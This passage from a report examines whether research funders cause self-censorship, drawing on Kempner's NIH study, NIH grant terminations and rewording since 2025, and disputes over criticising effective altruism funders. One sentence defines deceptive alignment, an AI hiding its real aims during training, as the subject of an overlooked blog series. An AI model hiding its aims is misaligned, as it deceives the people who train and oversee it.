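The consortium also gave grants to two think tanks that take money from the arms industry, the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security. According to the Quincy Institute, they were the two largest recipients of Pentagon contractors' money, with $10.2 million and $6.6 million. A foundation can pay for work at a think tank whose other donors have very different interests, but its grant won't protect the rest of the staff from those donors' influence.

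The 12 winning projects cover subjects such as crisis communication, nuclear weapons in space and the effects of nuclear war. None has disarmament or the ban treaty in its title. That could reflect the funders' preferences, or few people may have proposed such work. The consortium has published data on who applied, what they proposed and how it chose among them, so outsiders can begin to compare the winners with the rejected applicants.

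## How US health researchers changed their applications under political scrutiny

After a political dispute in 2003, the sociologist Joanna Kempner had a better opportunity to measure self-censorship in health research than Egeland and Pelopidas had at nuclear policy think tanks. Activists had compiled a list of researchers whose work they objected to. The list reached the NIH, but the agency cancelled nothing. Kempner could then try to contact everyone on the list and ask what they had changed.

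### The list that reached the NIH

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed defunding five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. He thought research on devastating diseases deserved public money much more than these studies did. The House of Representatives rejected his amendment by two votes. At a hearing that October, Republicans asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of the five grants and five others.

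The next day a committee employee tried to send Zerhouni's office the list of ten grants but sent the wrong document. It listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for work on sexual behaviour, drug use and other behaviour connected with HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said the list was its own. Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore it, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant anyway. The review concluded that all the studies were scientifically sound, and in January 2004 he defended them in a letter to Congress. All the researchers kept their grants.

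### What the researchers changed

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers for about an hour each between October 2005 and June 2006. She picked them at random from groups that differed in seniority, employer and how prominently Congress had named them. Their answers helped her write a survey, which she sent to all 162 people involved in the controversy. Eighty-two (51%) completed it.

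| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Became more likely to look for money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 5% (four people) |
| Became more committed to the research | About 10% |

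The words they removed included "gay", "AIDS", "homophobia" and "needle-exchange". One researcher wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Others changed the research itself. One gave up studies of single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in heterosexual marriages. Another had a proposal on men who have sex with men that reviewers had already commented on, but put off revising it. (Kempner's abstract states that a quarter eliminated entire topics, but her detailed results divide that quarter into the 17% who dropped studies and the 7% who reframed them.)

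Two of the four who changed careers took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, so they no longer had to raise their own pay from grants. A third moved abroad, and the fourth left academic research. Several others were proud to be on the list, but even those who had become more committed to their work censored themselves in some way.

Most respondents (71%) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 55% thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. But only 34% thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner explains that many expected careful wording to protect them. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again. Interviewees said that only federal grants could pay for the large projects they wanted to run, so most had to adapt to the NIH.

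### Strong evidence of anticipation, but no comparison group

Kempner's study measures anticipatory self-censorship better than most because the NIH had defended the researchers and taken nothing away from them. The researchers changed their plans because of what they thought might happen next. Kempner also counted a change only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it, which excludes routine tailoring of applications to a funder's priorities.

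Some of the changes were also responses to advice from NIH staff. Researchers said that staff often recommended removing words, and one felt that such advice could amount to asking for a different project. Grantees in AI governance have to interpret similar hints from grantmakers.

Outsiders had drawn up the list, so Kempner knew how many people hadn't answered her survey. Even if none of those 80 had changed anything, about 26% of the whole group would have removed words and 9% would have dropped studies. The true shares could also be higher than in her survey, because three people refused to take part for fear that the data would be subpoenaed.

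The study has no comparison group. Researchers abandon projects for many reasons, and two or three years later they may blame a famous controversy for ending a study that would have failed anyway. Kempner accepts that her data can't establish cause and effect. She could have surveyed similar NIH grantees who were not on the list, but the right group is hard to choose. Other researchers on sexual behaviour followed the same news and may have become cautious too, which would make the effect look too small. Cancer geneticists had little to fear, but their projects may end for different reasons. Either group would also leave out any student who heard about the list and chose another subject, because it would include only people who had already won NIH grants.

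*Stakeholder controls and conflicts in research funding and publication* (Buckley, 2022) describes a survey in which McCrabb and colleagues asked a different group of health researchers about open pressure from funders. Each researcher was the principal author of an article cited in a medical review, and 18% of the 104 who replied said that funders had tried to influence the publication of results. None of these cases involved industry funding. But Buckley points out that McCrabb and colleagues didn't report how many grants the researchers had received from each kind of funder, so perhaps none had relied on industry alone.

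The 18% and Kempner's 51% come from different people answering different questions, so they do not show that self-censorship is three times as common as interference. McCrabb and colleagues would also have missed most of what Kempner was looking for, because they started from published articles and a dropped study doesn't produce one.

### Orders from the NIH since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and what he called gender ideology. The NIH, which had protected its grantees from politicians in 2003, began to carry out this policy by cancelling grants. The grants it terminated between February and August were worth roughly $2.5 billion, according to CIDRAP. The Wall Street Journal (2026) cites a later estimate by Grant Witness that nearly 5,800 NIH grants had been terminated, frozen or disrupted since March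 2025. Court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them, but by then universities had laid off staff and abandoned projects.

Cancelling a grant because of its subject is an explicit instruction to stop the research. The NIH also gave orders about wording. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes guidance of 4 March 2025 that required staff to check each award before releasing more money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its text contained DEI language, staff had to request a version without it. A federal court struck down the directives in June 2025, but the NIH later described renegotiated titles and abstracts as terms of the award.

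Xie and colleagues compared public summaries of the same grants in successive years to see what the reviews changed. They examined 5,461 continuing grants whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of 235 sensitive terms. By the 2025 fiscal year, 39.7% of the summaries contained none of the terms, compared with 0.08% a year earlier. The edits mostly left harmless uses such as "a minority of cells" in place, so whoever made them was considering what the terms meant in context.

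The changes also outlasted the directives. Xie and colleagues identified 200 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group in their summaries in 2025 and also had records for 2026. Only three named the group again. Grantees may have been cautious, or they may just have kept wording that had become a condition of their funding.

Rewording helped researchers less if they studied sexual and gender minorities. Of the grants that named these groups, 46.7% were at some point on Grant Witness's list of terminations, compared with 4.8% of all grants, although the NIH may since have reinstated most of them. After Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of sensitive terms, the NIH institute and the type of grant, the gap was still 37.8 percentage points. The equivalent gap was 3.2 points for grants that named Hispanic people and close to zero for those that named Black people. If grants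 are being terminated because of the group they study, researchers who want to be safe have to change their subject as well as their wording.

### Researchers who received no order

Edited summaries of continuing grants are poor evidence that researchers anticipated what the NIH wanted, because the agency had asked for many of the edits. New applications should be better evidence, since applicants decide for themselves what to write. They had reason to be careful because in December 2025 the NIH introduced an automated screen that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms. A lawsuit alleges that the agency built the screen from words common in the grants it had terminated. Until the terms became known in June 2026, applicants had to guess them, much as researchers in 2003 had guessed that their critics used a keyword search.

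Mehta and Jena studied the abstracts of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants from 2024 and 2025. According to BMJ Group's summary, the frequency of diversity-related words fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025. It fell most sharply between October and November 2024, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words. Mehta and Jena also compared 1,967 grants that had abstracts from both years, and found that these words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

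Researchers who received grants in November 2024 had written their applications long before that month's presidential election, so the fall that month is hard to explain as anticipation of Trump taking office. Xie and colleagues suggest that later revisions to the grant summaries could explain it. Among continuing grants that the NIH issued before 20 January 2025, the summaries had changed for 22.8% of those with sensitive terms and 0.8% of those without. They conclude that someone revised these texts after the award. If the same happened to new grants, some of the apparent fall in late 2024 comes from edits made in 2025.

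Newly awarded grants also reflect the NIH's choices as well as the applicants'. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the NIH made about 15% fewer competitive grants in the 2025 fiscal year and that the number of funded projects containing the word "women" fell by 31%. If both figures cover the same kinds of grant, the share of projects with that word fell by about 19% (0.69 ÷ 0.85 = 0.81). The NIH may have rejected more of these proposals, applicants may have avoided the word, or fewer people may have proposed to study women. The agency also published far fewer targeted calls. Elizabeth Ginexi, a former NIH programme officer who strongly opposes the changes, counts 83% fewer funding announcements in 2025 than in recent years in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*

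A study of economists avoids this problem because no agency selects or edits the texts. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used working papers, which economists post online before journal review. They searched 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for terms that US agencies had reportedly flagged. Because "equity" in economics often means shares in a company, they used a language model to identify abstracts where a flagged word concerned gender, race or the environment. About 11% of the papers had such an abstract.

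Rohner and colleagues then compared American universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with those that get less. After 2024, the share of papers with a flagged word in one of these contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the universities that rely more on federal money. This difference remained when they left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so it was not limited to researchers protecting a current grant. They suggest that self-censorship is the most likely explanation, though pressure from university administrators would also fit the results.

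The result is fairly fragile. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 5% of the time if there were no real effect, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of their team's. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a fall of 7.5 points, using fewer papers and measuring universities' dependence on a single agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF). The study also provides only indirect evidence about health researchers. But it has the comparison group that Kempner's lacked, and it suggests that a funder's preferences can affect work it doesn't pay for.

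### A changed word and a changed project

A researcher who writes "women at risk" instead of "sex workers" in an application may still recruit the same sex workers, ask them the same questions and publish the same findings. Someone who counts grants that mention sex workers would then wrongly conclude that the research had stopped. Most of the researchers Kempner studied described their own deletions as cosmetic.

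Researchers can also switch to a synonym. According to Grist (2026), NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. Some scientists were probably studying much the same thing under another name, though Grist also attributes part of the fall to NSF staff approving fewer climate grants.

Some of the words that disappeared in 2025 may have been there to please an earlier administration. Government Executive (2026) describes a team that applied to the NSF in late 2024 to study climate and farming in the Midwest. Promising to talk to a diverse group of farmers made sense then, but the phrase had become a serious liability by the time the NSF considered the proposal a few months later. At the NIH, the share of new grants with at least one of the 235 sensitive terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and Xie and colleagues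 found a similar rise among grants held by the same researchers.

Other words gave real information about the research. In the small share of new grants with published data on trial participants, the proportion of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the grant's title named Black people than when the grant didn't mention them. Removing a group's name can hide what a study is about, or it can be the first sign that the study has changed.

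Xie and colleagues had reviewers compare the 2024 and 2025 summaries of 70 projects whose summaries had dropped the name of a racial or ethnic group. In 20 cases only the wording differed, but in 49 the new summary changed an aim or another part of the research that concerned the group. Rohner and colleagues likewise attribute about half of the fall among economists to papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, although neither that half nor the rest is statistically significant on its own. Flagged words about the environment became less common at the more dependent universities, but the topic showed no clear decline.

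A grant summary could list new aims and still describe the old project, so Xie and colleagues checked public registries of clinical trials, which the 2025 reviews did not cover. The table compares trials linked to grants whose summaries stayed the same with trials linked to grants whose summaries stopped naming a particular population, such as racial and ethnic groups, sexual and gender minorities, or people on low incomes.

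| What happened by September 2026 | Summary unchanged | Group no longer named |
|---|---|---|
| An active trial stopped early or was suspended | 2.5% (13 of 529) | 4.5% (8 of 179) |
| A trial's entry criteria stopped naming the group | 4.8% (5 of 105) | 15.6% (7 of 45) |
| The project registered a new trial naming the group | 6.2% | 6.4% |

New trials were about equally common in both columns, which suggests that many projects continued much as before. Entry criteria changed more often when the summary had changed, but this difference is based on only 12 trials and could be due to chance. Most trials take years, so the effects on whom researchers study may not be visible yet.

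The distinction matters for official statistics because the NIH uses software that reads the text of grants to sort them into spending categories. Among continuing projects in its minority health category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those that no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The NIH's published total for minority health fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year. Among the grants that Xie and colleagues could trace, about a fifth of the net fall came from projects that were still funded but had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group and were no longer in the category. Kempner had the same problem in 2008, when she could not use keyword searches to find out whether funding for sexuality research had dropped.

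Full applications would help show whether researchers changed their research or only its wording, because they include the specific aims, methods and budget. The NIH doesn't publish the aims, and outsiders rarely see rejected applications. Unfunded proposals from before 2025 that researchers later resubmitted would be especially useful. Readers who didn't know the dates could compare the two versions, ignore changes the first reviewers had requested, and note whether the participants or the main question had changed. For the researcher who studies "women at risk", the protocol approved by her university's ethics committee would also show whether she still plans to recruit sex workers.

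These documents would not show proposals that people decided not to write. To find those, researchers would have to repeat Kempner's survey, also include people in less exposed fields, and ask everyone which projects they had abandoned before asking why.

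## The dispute over "Democratising Risk" and the fear of losing funds

Existential risk studies is the field concerned with threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Most of the evidence that its researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing money comes from people who chose to speak, many of them anonymously. There is no list of researchers like the one Kempner had, which let her ask each person what they had dropped. The best-known case began in December 2021, when two early-career researchers published a critique of their own field under their own names.

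*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) attacked the most influential ideas in its field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Their field shared people, institutions and a funder with early AI governance. GovAI, for example, began inside FHI, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp also counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI, though not all of these risks were existential.

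### What the paper argued

According to Cremer and Kemp, a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. It combines transhumanism (support for using technology to move beyond present human limits), total utilitarianism (the goal of the greatest possible sum of well-being), and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future).

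These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes both extinction and a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, citing a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also worry that the promise of an enormous future could be used to justify dangerous measures now. They recommend separating the study of extinction from the question of which future is best, using a wider range of methods, and making policy recommendations more democratically.

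"Democratising Risk" makes a fairly modest argument about money. It lists the field's rich donors in a footnote and says that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders", citing Holden Karnofsky's essays. Bostrom had published the main ideas years before Open Philanthropy existed, so the funder can't have created them, though its grants may have helped them spread further than rival ideas. By May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had a combined 1,046 citations, while one of the few alternative frameworks had 24. But the alternative dated only from 2018, and citation counts don't measure the effect of funding.

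### What Cremer and Kemp saw and what they inferred

When the paper came out, Cremer described the reaction to its drafts. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. She wrote that the two of them had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish, whether potential funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

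Some of her claims have much firmer support than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some reviewers tried to prevent publication | Cremer and Kemp's own dealings with them |
| Senior scholars feared that criticism would cost them grants | What the scholars told them in private |
| This fear was the main reason for the opposition | Those conversations and an inference about motives |
| Other people agreed with the paper but would not say so publicly | What those people told them in private |
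| Funders would in fact punish critics | Other people's belief, which Cremer and Kemp could not confirm |

On the last point, Cremer said, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She did not name the scholars, which protected their privacy but means nobody else can ask them what they said or meant.

Money was probably not the only reason for the hostility. Cremer found that the best predictor of a negative reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. Some reviewers accused the pair of bad intentions or a lack of rigour, and she suspected that the complaints about rigour were really about friendship and community membership. But some reviewers may have had good reasons to find the paper weak, and outsiders have not seen the earlier drafts.

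### Whether anyone had retaliated

The most detailed reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity. The commenter found it inconceivable that FHI, which had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, would lose money because of one paper. Open Philanthropy had funded dozens of AI organisations, and some of their staff had surely written things that contradicted its views. CSER had no Open Philanthropy grant to lose, since it did not appear in the funder's grants database.

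The commenter also objected that people went from saying "these concerns could be real" to concluding that they were. The commenter had spent three years in the movement's central organisation, had spoken privately with its leaders many times, and had looked for a clear case of retaliation without finding one. A critic who claimed to have spent months gathering reports of censorship had written an article whose relevant part described only one specific incident, a moderator's deletion of a Facebook post in 2013.

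FHI's grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated some disagreement. The point about CSER is weaker, because an institution without a grant may still hope for one, and Cremer had written about potential funders. The commenter also had a reason to think well of a new employer.

Cremer largely agreed with this reply. She had asked the senior scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to punish them and found their arguments unconvincing. Her own experience with its staff suggested the opposite. But she was troubled that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had believed in the danger and acted on it. She wrote that researchers lower in the hierarchy could act as if Open Philanthropy would behave badly even if it behaved perfectly well.

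Another commenter imagined a director who thinks a researcher's paper is poor and, to avoid a painful argument, tells the researcher it will put the institution's funding at risk. The commenter offered no evidence that this had happened to Cremer and Kemp, and another participant found the suggestion insulting. Still, when a researcher reports a warning about funders, it's possible that the funder made no threat and that the director doesn't believe there is one.

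### How a mistaken fear can last

A director can have a stronger reason than the researcher to stop a critical paper. Suppose a researcher earns $80,000 a year at an institute with a $3 million grant, and she and her director both see a 2% chance that her paper would cost the institute that grant. Her expected loss is 2% of a year's salary, or $1,600, which she might well accept for a paper she believes in. The director's expected loss is 2% of the whole grant, or $60,000, and the paper will do little for the director's reputation. The director may therefore advise against publication even though both think the funder would almost certainly tolerate it.

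If she takes the advice, neither of them learns whether the 2% estimate was right. Colleagues may then hear that she dropped a paper because of the funder, and some will take this as evidence that the funder is dangerous.

Ordinary rejections can reinforce the belief. If a funder approves 15% of proposals and ignores what applicants have said about it, about 85% of critics who apply will still be rejected, and few of them will know why. Ozzie Gooen, the founder of QURI, noted in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* (Gooen, 2023) that funders very rarely criticise organisations publicly, and that they mainly signal a project is bad by not funding it.

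Gooen had done some grantmaking and knew many of the movement's funders personally, but they still made him nervous. He blamed this mostly on there being only a few funders, whose opinions seemed highly correlated. For someone who didn't know them well, upsetting one could "feel like a lifetime ban" from almost every senior position.

### "Doing EA Better" and the missing critiques

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism (EA) movement published *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words, under the name ConcernedEAs. They wrote that most of them worked on existential risk and that most had insecure, grant-dependent work or were living on savings while applying for funding (ConcernedEAs, 2023).

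ConcernedEAs thought the movement welcomed "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a charity's programme 12% higher, but resisted "deep" ones that questioned its basic methods or its prominent figures. They believed funders who said they valued pluralism, but found it hard to rely on this when few deep critiques seemed to win grants and grantmakers had such similar backgrounds. They concluded that anyone with an important project that might look like a deep critique would be rational to put it aside.

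ConcernedEAs also cited what had happened to Cremer and Kemp, but made a stronger claim than Cremer had. She did not know whether the fear of funders was justified, while they wrote that the evidence was "strongly suggestive" that deep critiques would drastically reduce a person's chances of funding. Repeating her story added little to the evidence for this. They also said they had repeatedly seen grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the people doing it weren't sufficiently "value-aligned". That would be more direct evidence, but a reader would need to know which work it was and what the grantmakers said.

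A researcher who disagreed with the essay asked for examples of critiques that people had suppressed. ConcernedEAs answered that the chilling effect kept critiques from being published, "so of course there are few examples to point to". They pointed to *Democratising Risk*, to their own essay, and to commenters who said they had kept quiet for fear of losing money or access. The researcher replied that it was somewhat self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then use this as evidence that people have to.

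*EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (ConcernedEAs, 2023), an extract from the essay, gives another example. Someone worried about damaging their career used a pseudonym to enter a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Their entry warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and it won nothing. FTX's collapse later showed that the subject deserved more attention, but a contest can overlook a good entry without anyone wanting to silence its author.

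### Whether missing examples are evidence

A chilling effect would reduce the number of published critiques. But suppose 40 people in one field have a serious criticism and 30 of them keep quiet, while in another field only 10 people have one and all of them publish. Both fields end up with 10 critiques, so readers can't tell from the number of publications which field has the chilling effect.

Some people have criticised Open Philanthropy openly, so a lack of critics doesn't explain the shortage of known retaliation. If the funder habitually punished critics, there should be cases to find. One way to look for them would be to compare critics' later grants with those of similar people who had kept quiet. Cremer and Kemp's paper was published as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), but this doesn't show whether the dispute affected either researcher's funding.

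The distinction between shallow and deep critiques could also make the claim impossible to refute. The researcher who disputed the essay pointed out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined the FTX Future Fund, was very young when he criticised the movement's views on economic growth, and that the movement had rewarded him richly. ConcernedEAs could respond that his critique was shallow. Someone would have to classify critiques before learning how the critics fared, so that the label didn't depend on the outcome.

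If fear of funders suppresses criticism, people who don't need the money should criticise more, and there is some sign that they do. One participant in an online discussion had seen only one criticism of Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge, a programme that gave money to other grantmakers, and it came from a funder that didn't depend on Open Philanthropy. Gooen thought that the loudest critics tended to have the least to lose, while the people who could give the best criticism generally stayed quiet. But independent critics may also speak up because they disagree more, and people whom a funder has refused may criticise it out of anger.

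Dated drafts would be better evidence, especially with messages from the time that explain why the work stopped. Researchers could give them to a trusted outsider, who would report how many drafts there were without naming anyone. The outsider could also judge the drafts' quality, since a researcher who abandons a weak paper may find it more comfortable to blame the funder. One commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* complained that the essay didn't distinguish good critiques from bad ones.

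### Accounts of fear and of freedom

Some public critics describe a friendly reception. One, who writes the blog *Ineffective Altruism*, told Gooen that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak at their events and were more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to. But he also said that he had sometimes been frightened, and that he didn't want to speak for people who raised other criticisms or held other positions.

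Another public critic told Gooen that even he found criticising the movement stressful. He knew many people who thought longtermism implausible but had decided, rationally in his view, that it wasn't smart to say so. He added that a funder could wrongly conclude that everyone speaks freely, because the people around it mostly agree with it and feel safe objecting to details, while those with larger disagreements say nothing.

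Critics can also give up because few people respond, even if their income is secure. A third commenter described a well-qualified machine learning researcher who had posted a critical series on deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI system might hide its real aims during training. The posts drew one or two thoughtful comments.

In AI governance, Jason Green-Lowe criticised the main funders by name, but he finished his series after they had refused to fund his organisation and it had closed. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who isn't an AI governance researcher, also spoke publicly after losing Good Ventures' support. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, he claims that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. After that, he says, a project had to be obviously safe for Good Ventures' reputation,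 because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions.

The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a representative. A commenter who said they knew little of the background thought Moskovitz's objections to Habryka's organisation were mainly moral. Both men's motives are hard for outsiders to establish. But if Habryka is right about the lack of contact, applicants would have had good reason to avoid any project that needed an exception.

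Comparing the numbers of frightened and confident accounts is not a reliable way to estimate how common fear is. In a field of 1,000 people, 100 would be afraid of a funder if the rate were 10%, and 500 if it were half. Either group could easily supply ten authors for an essay like *Doing EA Better*. People who are not afraid have little reason to write about it, and a grantee who praises a funder's openness might be hoping to please the funder.

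Anonymity lets frightened people speak, but it also protects anyone who exaggerates. Readers can't tell whether ten anonymous people are describing ten incidents or one. ConcernedEAs said they had reached most of their criticisms independently and had seen most of the things they described several times, and they offered more detail to anyone who doubted them. This helps, but staying anonymous limited how much detail they could give.

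A pseudonym doesn't prove fear either. One pseudonymous critic who commented on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* said that spreading power more widely would not have persuaded them to use their real name. They thought some people might use pseudonyms for personal reasons because the movement was unusually willing to take pseudonymous criticism seriously. Still, if someone says they are afraid, that is good evidence that they are, whether or not they are right about the funder.

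### What a funder can do

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that its opinions can distort grantees' work. In its guidance on relations with grantees, it says that when staff suggest an activity, grantees occasionally change their plans or propose a major project to carry it out, even if they have good reasons to think the activity is a bad idea. This is stronger evidence that grantees adapt to a funder's views than a complaint from a rejected applicant, because a funder has little to gain by admitting it.

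*Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* advises funders to seek out blunt people and those "too powerful to care what we think", who can report problems they know about that others are afraid to mention. It also recommends regular anonymous surveys of grantees. Coefficient Giving uses its own survey.

Other funders run similar surveys. GiveWell (2025) sent its first anonymous survey to 55 people it had worked with during grant investigations. With a group that small, a detailed answer might identify its author. Ford Foundation's *Closing the feedback loop* describes how the foundation surveys its grantees every two years with an outside organisation, the Center for Effective Philanthropy. In four surveys between 2008 and 2017, grantees consistently told the foundation that it had much to improve, and it says it made concerted efforts to apply the feedback in 2017.

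The questions funders usually ask grantees may miss self-censorship. In Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Funder-Grantee Relationships*, for example, grantees rate from 1 to 7 how comfortable they feel approaching the foundation if a problem arises. A grantee who would happily report a late payment could answer 7 and still never publish an attack on the foundation's ideas. It would be more useful to ask grantees whether they had dropped or softened any work in the past two years because of how the funder might react. Rejected applicants and people who decided not to apply should get the same question.

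ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that public criticism was safe. A funder that intended to punish critics could easily promise tolerance, so paying critics is more convincing than a promise. Will MacAskill, one of the philosophers whose work Cremer and Kemp criticised, responded to their account by offering to fund or otherwise help people who wanted to write in-depth critiques of effective altruism or longtermism.

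A funder that pays critics also chooses among them, and may prefer those whose objections it already finds reasonable. ConcernedEAs suggested a separate foundation, run by independent people, to investigate and criticise effective altruism and other philanthropy. A funder could do something similar on a small scale by giving money to an outside panel and taking no part in choosing which critics it supports. Cremer wanted to go further and break up the large funding bodies. Another researcher asked who could do this, since most of these bodies are private foundations.

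None of these measures deals directly with the people who worried Cremer most, the senior researchers who act on what they think a funder wants. A funder could write to the heads of all the institutions it supports, say that staff publications won't count against the institution, and ask them to pass the letter on to junior researchers. If a director then warned a researcher about the funder, she could show him the letter or ask the funder herself.

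The funder would also have to show that it had kept its word, but it could not promise to renew every critic's grant, since some critics do poor research. Whenever it refused funding to someone who had publicly criticised it, it could let an outside reviewer read the files, and it could publish how many of those decisions the reviewer thought unfair. The reviewer would need to see emails and notes as well as the final decision, because a grantmaker who refused a grant out of resentment would be unlikely to say so in the decision.
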